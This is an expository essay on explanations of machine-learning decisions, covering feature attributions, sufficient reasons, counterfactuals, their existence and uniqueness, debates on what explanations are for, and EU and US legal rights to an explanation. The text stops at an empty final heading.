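# Existence, uniqueness and evaluation of explanations for machine-learning decisions

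## What is an explanation of a model's decision, and when would it exist or be unique?

A machine-learning model is a function $f$ that a computer has fitted to examples. Given an input $x$, such as the income, savings and credit history on a loan application, it returns an output $f(x)$, which may be a decision, a score or a label. An explanation of the decision is an answer to the question "why $f(x)$?". *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) notes that people ask this when a model refuses a loan, makes a diagnosis or sifts job applications. The field that tries to answer it is called "explainable AI" or "interpretability". Many of its methods use a second algorithm to explain the decisions of a model that already exists. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, write this second algorithm as $E$. It takes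 in $x$ and the decision $y = f(x)$, has access to $f$ and sometimes to the training data, and returns an explanation $E(x, y)$.

The question "why $f(x)$?" is incomplete because why-questions usually imply a contrast between what happened and some alternative. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call these the "fact and foil", a phrase borrowed from philosophers. A loan applicant probably cares less about why her credit score has its exact value than about why it falls below 700. Different forms of explanation get the foil from different sources.

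### Four forms of answer

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. LIME (2016) runs the model on many altered copies of $x$ and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to $x$. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. If the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, starting with none known, a feature's Shapley value is the change in expected output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. SHAP fills in the unrevealed features from reference data, so the scores add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output on that data. Integrated Gradients suits models whose output changes smoothly with the input, such as neural networks. It follows a straight line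 from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to $x$. Each feature's score is the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line, multiplied by the change in the feature's value from the reference input to $x$.

A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a minimal set of the input's own feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) call a set of feature values a "weak abductive explanation" of $f(x)$ if $x$ has those values and every possible input that has them also receives the decision $f(x)$. The set is an abductive explanation if no smaller part of it meets this condition. A set of five values can therefore qualify alongside a set of two, provided that none of the five can be removed without losing the guarantee. If a lender's model refuses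 everyone with a recent bankruptcy and approves some other people, the bankruptcy alone is a sufficient reason for refusing a bankrupt applicant, whatever their income. The foil is every other way of filling in the application form. The Anchors method relaxes the guarantee by requiring the decision to hold in a chosen share of randomly altered inputs rather than in all of them.

A counterfactual is a changed input, usually the nearest allowed one, that receives a different decision. Watson and colleagues formulate the search as finding the input $x'$ with the lowest $cost(x, x')$ among all those with $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The user supplies the cost function, which is normally a measure of distance. In an example that Bordt and colleagues use, Mr Smith would have received the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. The word "counterfactual" here concerns only what the model returns for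 another input, which is a narrower sense than it has in the study of causes. A counterfactual also doesn't have to offer recourse, meaning a change a person could make to get the decision they want. Watson and colleagues illustrate the output of a rival method with a counterfactual that sets the person's age to 91 and their occupation to "retired".

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation of a model's internal mechanism into two parts, what algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs it. In a vision model that recognises rectangles, for example, some modules might detect edges, others right angles, and a last component might check that four right angles are present. The part of the network that runs the algorithm is called a circuit. The translation between the circuit's activations and the algorithm's variables has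 to be consistent, meaning that running the network one step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm one step. Some researchers look for the circuit first and interpret it afterwards, while others start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for it. Both approaches usually aim to explain a behaviour over many inputs, and a single decision only as an instance of that behaviour.

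The first three forms are closely related because each involves sufficiency. Watson and colleagues prove that the quantity SHAP averages measures how sufficient a set of features is for the output. Anchors searches for conditions sufficient for the actual decision, and a counterfactual search looks for the smallest change sufficient for the opposite decision. These methods still answer different questions about the same function, and their answers need not resemble each other.

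### Existence and uniqueness

Whether an explanation exists or is unique is defined only relative to an explanation criterion, which is the condition an object must meet to count as an explanation of a given output. For a fixed model, input and criterion, an explanation exists if at least one object meets the criterion, and it is unique if exactly one does.

Under natural criteria, a decision can have no explanation, exactly one, or many. If an explanation must be an input that differs from $x$ in one feature and gets the other decision, the number can depend on the model. On a breast-cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found many such inputs for a linear regression but none for a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees), although the two had similar error. On a dataset of German loan applicants, with no limit on how many features could change, they counted more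 than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that Shapley values give exactly one list of scores once the value function is specified. This function is the rule that determines the model's output when only some of the features are known. Cooper and Amgoud list existence as a desirable property of explanation methods under the name "Success", which requires every input to have at least one explanation.

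*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general version. To set an explanation task is to choose a distribution $\mu$ over questions about the model, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of how far an answer is from the truth. A candidate explanation $e$ then has an expected error

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(q(f), S_e(q))\right],$$

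where $q(f)$ is the true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that $e$ implies. The lowest error that any admissible candidate reaches is the residual risk. If the criterion is "best available", something will normally meet it, however bad; if the criterion is "error below 5 per cent" and the residual risk is 20 per cent, nothing does. The task is identifiable if only one candidate reaches the minimum, give or take differences that everyone has agreed to ignore in advance.

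Requiring an explanation to answer more questions perfectly can only shrink the set of candidates, and admitting more kinds of candidate can only enlarge it. So a person who wants a unique explanation should tighten the criterion, at the risk that no candidate will satisfy it. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind, that no single explanation that simplifies a model can stay faithful to it under every distribution of inputs. A simplified explanation is wrong in some rare region, and the error shows when the inputs shift towards that region. The theorem assumes that the explanation differs from the model somewhere, so its conclusion fails when a needlessly complicated network has a simple exact equivalent.

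### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the behaviour of the model it explains. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. The quantity $L_\mu$ is one measure of unfaithfulness, and its value depends on which questions are chosen. LIME was originally promoted as a way to explain any classifier "in an interpretable and faithful manner" (quoted in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, 2025), but a method can be interpretable without being faithful.

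*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Its AI counterpart uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the untrained network had internal activations that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier reading those activations did better than trivially at telling the two apart. The network had learned nothing, but a reader could easily take these results as evidence that it represents sentiment. The paper acknowledges that this is an easy case, because a standard statistical correction removes the correlations. Bordt and colleagues similarly found that SHAP scores for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. The look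 of an explanation is therefore poor evidence about what a model has learned, although both sets of scores could still be faithful, since the second may accurately describe a useless model.

Terminology varies between papers. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, uses "plausibility" to mean how closely a counterfactual resembles realistic data. That is a separate property, and "realism" is a clearer name for it.

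### Where many explanations come from

For one decision, at least five choices can multiply the answers:

- The form. "Low income counted against Mr Smith" and "10,000 euros more would have been enough" are answers of different kinds.
- The method and its settings. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on one person and one model. SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while scores from DiCE, a counterfactual method, put the ninth on top. LIME's scores also depend on how quickly the weight of the altered copies falls with distance, and SHAP's on the reference data. In a toy dataset with two groups of people, replacing one group by everybody as the reference moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other.
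- The model. Two equally accurate models can give contradicting attributions for the same input, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes.
- The input's neighbourhood. A local explanation describes the model around one $x$, and it can change when $x$ changes, even slightly.
- The criterion. People do not agree on what explanations are for, so they do not agree on what an explanation has to satisfy.

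Narwaria (2021), in *Does Explainable Machine Learning Uncover the Black Box in Vision Applications?*, argues that a single label such as "zebra" can have $m \times n \times p$ explanations, given $m$ images of the object, $n$ models and $p$ explanation methods. In his example, LIME picked out the legs when a network recognised the zebra in one photograph, and the middle of the body when the same network recognised it in another. He regards this as a defect, but a network need not use the same part of the animal in two different photographs, so the raw count is weak evidence of a problem.

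Randomness in the computation can also make explanations disagree, and this is easy to confuse with the other causes. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, Alice, whose refusal SHAP attributed mainly to the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. A second run on the same model and application attributed it mainly to her savings, checking account and credit history. SHAP fills in missing features from a random sample of other applicants, and the sample had changed. Both runs estimate the same Shapley values, defined relative to the full training data, so the disagreement is estimation error. A larger sample should reduce this error, but it would not resolve a disagreement between explanations that fit the model equally well.

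### Plurality and conflict

Having many explanations is harmless when they answer different questions, or when they answer the same question and can all be true, as when a decision has two sufficient reasons. Explanations conflict only when they give incompatible answers to the same question. According to Méloux and colleagues, two mechanistic explanations conflict if they share the same goal and the same way of simplifying but posit different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. The attributions "income contributed most" and "savings contributed most" conflict only if they concern the same model and input and use the same definition of contribution and the same reference data.

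By that standard, much of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP is not a conflict, because the two methods measure different things. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that it concedes their point, because Mr Smith asked one question and the bank can choose which method answers it. So the availability of several logically compatible explanations can still harm the person who receives one, at least when that person's interests conflict with those of whoever provides it.

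An explanation of a model's mechanism may not be unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that structurally distinct circuits can implement the same computation. If so, a search that returns a different circuit each time may only be finding different members of one equivalent family. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how circuit findings change with the analyst's choices, treats this as the strongest objection to its own design. Whether the circuits conflict depends on the question, because they agree on what the network computes but imply incompatible answers about which components to edit.

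When explanations really conflict, more evidence of the same kind may not settle which is right. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Let $p(o)$ be the distribution of everything observed and $q(z \mid o)$ a proposed link from the observations to a hidden mechanism $z$. The product $p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$ has the same marginal distribution over $o$ for every $q$, so even perfect knowledge of $p(o)$ cannot determine which $q$ is correct. Choosing between them requires either assumptions that rule out some of the $q$'s or observations of a new kind. Neural networks are easier to study than most systems, since a researcher with full access can read and change every activation. Whether this is enough to single out one explanation is the problem of identifiability.

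### Two loan rules

Two lending rules are small enough to check by hand. Each uses two yes/no features: whether the applicant's income is adequate and whether their savings are. The OR rule, the first example in Cooper and Amgoud, approves the loan if at least one is adequate. The AND rule approves it only if both are.

| Income adequate? | Savings adequate? | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
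| No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Approve | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Approve | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve |

The rules agree on the applicant who has both and on the applicant who has neither, so we can't tell from either decision alone which rule the lender used. There are only four possible applicants, so we can list every decision each rule makes without sampling. If a decision under one of these rules has several explanations, or none, that is therefore due to the criterion for what counts as an explanation.

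## What are explanations for, and why is there no agreed objective?

The criterion an explanation should meet depends on what the person asking for it wants to do with it. The purposes people name most often are debugging a model, learning about the world from it, obtaining recourse, contesting a decision, complying with a rule and deciding how far to trust the model. An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

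A developer debugging a model wants to know what it computes, including its mistakes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which explanation methods helped reveal that a watermark in the training images was correlated with the label, so a model could predict the label from the watermark. A developer can act on an accurate explanation of a model that uses the watermark, but a scientist would learn nothing from it about what the images show.

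Recourse and contestation can also require different explanations, although the same refused applicant may want both. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, an ICML paper, that a counterfactual that requires changing someone's age or race is useless for recourse, even if it is perfectly faithful. But if the applicant wants to contest the refusal, it may be most valuable to learn that a different age would have reversed it, since this may be evidence of discrimination.

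Trust differs from the other purposes of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be faithful when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. But if the aim is only to increase trust, a plausible explanation of a bad model achieves it. A more sensible aim is for people to trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and testing this requires human participants as well as a model.

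### What researchers and practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers say what their explanations are for. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes/no questions about the claims in each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). About 77 per cent of the papers claimed a new method as their main contribution, but only 11 per cent claimed to define explainability or interpretability formally. Far more claimed to test faithfulness (56 per cent) than to have run a user study (11 per cent). Around 20 per cent emphasised theory, but closer inspection showed that the theory usually concerned side issues.

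These figures are rough. The language model recorded claims without assessing their quality, so the 56 per cent includes even poor faithfulness tests. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere between about 70 and 96 per cent. Even a 12 per cent error rate is as large as the two figures of 11 per cent, so the real shares could be much lower or higher. The gap between 77 and 11 per cent is probably too wide for such errors to explain.

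The choice of papers also matters. Half were presented as studying models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly explaining black-box models after the fact, the practice that Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly criticise. They describe the papers as coming from 2023 and 2024, although their results also list ICLR 2025. In a smaller check of 2025 papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, formal definitions were even rarer (in none of the 79 vision papers and about 4 per cent of the 108 language papers), but user studies were more frequent, at nearly 20 per cent in each. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

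The same team sent a questionnaire to people who had used explanation methods, and analysed 34 responses. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were each a goal for 59 per cent of respondents, and debugging was a goal for 53 per cent. Only three people mentioned compliance. Nobody reported recourse or contesting a decision as a goal, perhaps because 71 per cent of respondents worked in academia and few had made decisions such as refusing a loan.

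Respondents more often chose their methods because they were easy to implement (53 per cent) or popular (47 per cent) than because rigorous research supported them (29 per cent). To check whether an explanation was correct, 44 per cent compared it with expert knowledge and 35 per cent used a quantitative metric, while 24 per cent either did not check or assumed the explanation was right because it matched their expectations. Fifteen people said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven must have said both.

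That combination is possible because an unchecked explanation can still suggest a useful experiment, but it makes the reported benefit hard to interpret. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and note that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. With 34 respondents, each person accounts for about three percentage points, so the questionnaire is better evidence that practice varies than of how common any one practice is.

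### The suppressor example

An example from Haufe and colleagues shows why it matters to say what an explanation is for. Let $y$, the quantity to predict, be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $n$ be random noise with mean zero that has nothing to do with $y$. The model sees two features:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The best model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, because the noise cancels and $y$ remains. (Haufe and colleagues give $x_2$ the opposite sign, so their model adds the two features.) The weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in magnitude, even though $x_2$ is independent of $y$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues suggest age as a realistic example. If a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the blood-pressure reading.

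Suppose that $y = 1$ and $n = 5$, so $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 5$. If SHAP fills in each missing feature independently of the other, it gives $x_1$ a score of $+6$ and $x_2$ a score of $-5$, which add up to the output of 1. LIME recovers the weights, $+1$ and $-1$. The nearest input on the boundary between the two decisions is $(5.5, 5.5)$, so a counterfactual changes each feature by 0.5. A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between the features also gives $x_2$ a nonzero score, because $x_2$ adds information once $x_1$ is known. Haufe and colleagues report proofs that all of these methods, as well as Integrated Gradients and several others, give importance to suppressors.

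Is $x_2$ important, then? It depends on which of several reasonable questions one is asking.

| Question about $x_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|
| If someone edits $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, does the output change? | Yes |
| Would the best model without $x_2$ be less accurate? | Yes |
| Does $x_2$ carry information about $y$ once $x_1$ is known? | Yes |
| Does $x_2$ by itself carry information about $y$? | No |
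| Across the data, does the model's output vary with $x_2$? | No |
| Would changing the noise in the world change $y$? | No |

The first answer concerns the function $f$, and the others also depend on the data or the process that generated it. The first and last answers differ because changing $x_2$ alone breaks the link between the features, whereas changing the noise itself would move both features together and leave the output the same. A developer deciding which inputs to drop should keep $x_2$, but a scientist would be wrong to infer from its score that $x_2$ is related to $y$.

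The whole model is a subtraction that anyone can read, so none of this uncertainty comes from a hidden computation. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that explanations of inherently interpretable models are faithful by construction, while Haufe and colleagues say that such models share the limitations of other explanation methods. They can both be right, because an explanation can describe a model perfectly without showing why that model was the best one for the data.

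Haufe and colleagues argue from this example that debugging, scientific discovery and choosing where to intervene all require an attribution method with the "statistical association property". A method has this property if it gives a feature non-zero importance only when that feature is statistically associated with $y$. In hiring, for instance, a model might put weight on an applicant's sex either because sex predicts the measure of job performance in the training data or because the model uses sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. A regulator would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the weight alone.

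But the statistical association property is too strict as a general requirement. Consider a third lending rule that approves an applicant if exactly one of income and savings is adequate. If half of all applicants have adequate income, half have adequate savings and the two are unrelated, then each feature by itself is independent of the decision, although together they determine it completely. A method with the property would have to give both features zero. This is a particular problem for the scientific purpose, since Haufe and colleagues themselves mention the hope that explanations will reveal interactions among genes that classical analysis misses. The property suits someone who wants features that are informative one at a time, but not someone looking for pure interactions or someone who only wants to know how $f$ responds to an edit.

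### Proposed remedies

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with the problem instead of the algorithm. Under their proposal, developers would find out what a group of users needs to know, turn that need into a formal problem, and design a method to solve it. They would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with a known answer, and only afterwards work on other qualities such as robustness. Haufe and colleagues criticise LIME partly because its inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. They prefer a method called Pattern, which relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the suppressor example, the output equals $y$, which varies with $x_1$ but not with $x_2$, so Pattern assigns no importance to $x_2$.

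Formal definitions make it possible to prove whether a method does what someone wants. But no proof can show that a formal problem captures what its users meant, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, and they recommend seeking agreement across disciplines instead. The score of $-5$ for $x_2$ is exactly correct under one precise definition of a Shapley value, but it would still mislead the scientist. Even if every paper in the survey had defined its objective, researchers could still disagree about which objective to pursue.

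A more ambitious remedy is to make causal structure the target of every explanation. Karimi (2026), in *Position* (a separate paper from the ICML one), divides the questions people ask into those about the data, the model and a single decision. Karimi claims that the true causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes, is both sufficient and necessary for answering all of them. This is appealing for the suppressor example, since a person who knew the causes of $x_1$ and the formula for $f$ could fill in every row of the table. However, the sufficiency claim nearly follows from a definition, because Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. The theorem also assumes no unmeasured common causes.

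The true causal model of something like loan repayment is rarely available, and Haufe and colleagues note that observational data alone cannot identify it. Causal explanation is a more realistic goal for questions about the machine-learning model itself, because the "causal model" is then the network's own computation, and a researcher can intervene on it directly. An applicant who only wants the lender's model to return a different answer does not need a full causal account of who repays loans, although she may need to know which of her other features would change if she raised her income.

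Moshkovitz and colleagues put more weight on usefulness. They propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers use an automated score only after showing that it predicts how well people perform a specific task. For example, researchers would test the hypothesis that short explanations are better separately for debugging and for auditing. This requires no universal definition of a good explanation, and experiments can disprove the hypotheses. However, an explanation may help with a task for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, and Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that their proposal doesn't fully solve the problem of tying explanations to the model's internals. Results for one task and one group of users may also not apply to others.

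They consider several objections to putting foundations first. One is that existing methods may be too flawed to be worth building theory around. They reply that foundations include clear goals and evaluations for future methods, as well as theorems about current ones. Another is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They reply that a good theory could save the effort now spent on dead ends, which is plausible but hard to verify in advance.

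The objection with the best historical support is that methods often come before theory in machine learning. Researchers discovered the architectures and algorithms of deep learning well before anyone could explain why they worked, and the explanation is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that better predictions gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which explainability lacks. I think this reply is largely right but supports only part of their position. Deep learning had a measure of success but no formal theory, so the comparison favours better evaluation more than it favours definitions. They aren't asking anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

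### What the law requires

Law can narrow the choice of objective without settling it. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the text of the regulation and the purposes of the underlying legislation require these reasons to be faithful to the model's decision. They also examine a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons by their attribution scores, and find that the legal setting justifies some of the choices it involves and leaves others open. A lender that accepts the duty to be accurate must therefore still decide what makes one reason more "principal" than another.

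In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

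The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right is mainly meant to let a person express a view on the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges said that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which changes to her personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, although the judgment doesn't require one or specify which of many possible changes to report.

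So the court wants an explanation to be both true to the actual process and short. These demands can conflict when the process is complicated, and the court says only that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain. Trade secrets don't automatically release it either. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The authority or court can therefore check an explanation even when the applicant cannot see everything behind it.

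Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly affected by a decision can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of it from those who use certain high-risk AI systems, unless other EU law already provides for this. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, the same purpose the Court of Justice gave for the data-protection right.

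Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) gave in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). The amending regulation of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed the main duties for systems under Article 86 until 2 December 2027, but not Article 86 itself. The article's practical effect before then is unclear, because the rules for classifying those systems as high-risk were also postponed, and another amended article generally exempts systems already on the market by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exemption could leave many people with a right to an explanation that is formally in effect but doesn't yet cover the system that decided their case.

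## Does every decision have a sufficient reason and a counterfactual, and only one of each?

A legal duty to explain a decision assumes that the decision has an explanation. For sufficient reasons and counterfactuals, we can check this assumption mathematically. Every decision of a fixed, deterministic model has at least one sufficient reason and may have a very large number of them. The decision may have no counterfactual, or it may have several nearest ones at the same distance from the input.

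### Reasons why and reasons why not

Number the features from $1$ to $n$ and write $x_i$ for the value of feature $i$ in the input $x$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the decision $f(x)$ if every input that agrees with $x$ on $S$ receives the same decision:

$$z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; f(z) = f(x).$$

Sufficient reasons are the minimal sufficient sets. A set $C$ is contrastive if changing only features in $C$ can flip the decision, meaning that some input $z$ has $f(z) \neq f(x)$ and agrees with $x$ on every feature outside $C$. A contrastive set is minimal if no proper subset of it is contrastive. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) treat sufficient reasons as answers to "why?" and minimal contrastive sets as answers to "why not?".

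A contrastive set lists features without giving new values for them, so it is less specific than a counterfactual. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that predicts that a married salesman earns at least 50,000 dollars. His occupation alone is a contrastive set, and the corresponding counterfactual is the same man with a service job. The features that a counterfactual changes always include at least one minimal contrastive set.

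Minimal sets can differ in size, so a sufficient reason is not always the smallest one. For example, one input in *ExplAIner* (2026) has both a two-feature and a three-feature reason. Some papers, such as *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), call any sufficient set a "sufficient reason", even if it is not minimal, which makes a decision appear to have more reasons.

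### Why a sufficient reason always exists

The set of all features is always sufficient, because only $x$ itself agrees with $x$ on every feature. To reduce this set to a sufficient reason, we delete each feature in turn, putting it back if the remaining features are not sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) presents this as the basic method for computing sufficient reasons.

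One pass through the features is enough. Adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, so if deleting a feature broke sufficiency when more of the others were still in place, deleting it at the end would break it too. The argument requires a deterministic model, because if a model decided borderline applications at random, even a complete application might not determine the decision. If a model refuses everybody, the procedure deletes every feature and leaves the empty set, which is correct because none of the applicant's features affected the decision.

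The result can depend on the order of deletion. The OR rule from the first section approves a loan if income or savings is adequate. For an applicant who has both, deleting income first leaves savings as the reason for approval, while deleting savings first leaves income. The AND rule requires both, so neither can be deleted and every order gives the same reason.

| Rule, for an applicant with both | Sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive sets |
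|---|---|---|
| OR | {income}, {savings} | {income, savings} |
| AND | {income, savings} | {income}, {savings} |

### The duality

The two columns of the table swap when the rule changes from OR to AND, which reflects a general theorem. One set "hits" another if they share at least one member. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal contrastive set, and that the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every sufficient reason. They derive this from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct argument.

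Suppose a set $S$ shares no feature with some contrastive set $C$. Then changing features in $C$ can flip the decision while leaving $S$ fixed, so $S$ is not sufficient. Conversely, if $S$ is not sufficient, some input agrees with $x$ on $S$ but gets a different decision. The features on which that input differs from $x$ form a contrastive set that shares no feature with $S$. So a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets.

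We can also use the theorem to determine when explanations are unique. For a model that doesn't give everyone the same decision, a decision has exactly one sufficient reason if and only if each of its minimal contrastive sets is a single feature. It has exactly one sufficient reason and one minimal contrastive set if and only if both consist of the same single feature. For example, under the AND rule, an applicant with adequate savings but inadequate income is refused. Her income alone guarantees refusal, and changing it is the only minimal way to be approved. Most decisions that depend on several features will have more than one sufficient reason or more than one minimal contrastive set.

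It also follows that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive set. An auditor checking whether an applicant's sex appears in any explanation of the decision to refuse her therefore needs to search only one of the two kinds.

Duality also provides a way to list every explanation. Marques-Silva describes an algorithm that repeatedly chooses a set of features to free and tests whether changing them can flip the decision. If they can, the algorithm shrinks the freed set to a minimal contrastive set. If they can't, it shrinks the remaining fixed features to a sufficient reason. It then rules out choices that would lead to an explanation it has already found, and stops when none remain. For the OR applicant, freeing both features yields the contrastive set {income, savings}. Freeing income alone yields the sufficient reason {savings}, and freeing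 savings alone yields {income}, which completes the list.

### How many reasons there can be

A single decision can have many thousands of sufficient reasons and minimal contrastive sets. Suppose a lender checks 20 yes/no criteria and approves anyone who meets at least 10. For an applicant who meets all 20, any 10 of them form a sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 reasons. She would have to fail 11 criteria to be refused, so there are 167,960 minimal contrastive sets. No decision based on 20 features can have more than 184,756 sufficient reasons, because no reason can contain another, and Sperner's theorem limits the size of such a collection.

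Simple models have this problem too. A decision tree reaches a decision through a series of tests, each depending on the result of the previous one. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that an input can have exponentially many sufficient reasons even if the tree is very shallow. With 63 yes/no features, its bound gives at least 431,000 reasons for a decision that the tree reaches after six tests. The number is so large because a reason can use features that are tested on other branches. The same tree has only 64 endpoints, and each endpoint with a different decision supplies at most one minimal contrastive set, so the decision has far fewer of these sets than sufficient reasons.

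These reasons don't conflict, since all of them are true at once. Marques-Silva suggests that when explanation methods disagree, they are also just giving different sufficient reasons. But this holds only if each method's output is sufficient, which LIME and SHAP don't guarantee.

Explaining the whole model instead of one decision can restore uniqueness. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is sufficient at every possible input. If all combinations of feature values are possible, there is only one minimal set, because it must include every feature that affects the output at some input and can leave out the rest. For both loan rules, this set is {income, savings}, so the explanation is unique but does not distinguish the OR rule from the AND rule.

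### When no counterfactual exists

If every input is allowed, a counterfactual exists unless the model gives them all the same decision. There may still be no nearest counterfactual. For example, if a lender approves incomes strictly above 30,000 euros and income can take any value, there is no smallest approved income. Rounding income to the nearest cent solves this.

Restrictions on the allowed changes cause more serious failures. Under the AND rule, an applicant with inadequate savings who cannot save more has no recourse, however much she earns. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) calls a decision "fixed" if no allowed change would produce the desired outcome. Some of its constraints apply to single features, such as age, which can only increase. Others link features, since a person who waits for a longer account history also grows older. Suppose a lender approves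 only people who have had an account for at least five years and are no older than 60. A 58-year-old with a two-year-old account needs three more years, and will be 61 by then. The lender would approve a 58-year-old with a five-year-old account, but this applicant can never meet that description.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) notes that few earlier papers on recourse mentioned fixed predictions. It attributes this partly to the practice of testing methods with simple constraints, and reports that infeasibility arose only under constraints that are hard to build into an algorithm. That can't be true of every model, because a single unchangeable feature is enough to prevent recourse under the AND rule. But the paper's main proposal, a procedure that certifies whether recourse exists, is sound, because an ordinary search that returns nothing may have stopped too early. *Understanding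 Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* extends the test from individuals to regions of inputs in which nobody has recourse, so a lender can find such regions before using the model on anyone.

Existence is also relative to the current model, since a retrained one might refuse the changed application.

### Ties for the nearest counterfactual

A decision can have more than one nearest counterfactual. If distance is the number of changed features, the AND applicant with both features adequate has two nearest counterfactuals, one without adequate income and one without adequate savings. The OR applicant with both features adequate has only one, in which neither feature is adequate.

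Whether there is only one nearest counterfactual can depend more on the choice of distance than on the model. In the suppressor example, the model was $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ and the input was $(6, 5)$. With straight-line distance, the only nearest point on the boundary is $(5.5, 5.5)$. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, every point on the line segment from $(5, 5)$ to $(6, 6)$ is equally near, so there are infinitely many nearest points. A lender can break such ties by giving some changes more weight than others, but its choice of weights then determines the explanation. A nearest counterfactual may also be uninformative because the change is too small to notice.

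### What exact reasons can reveal

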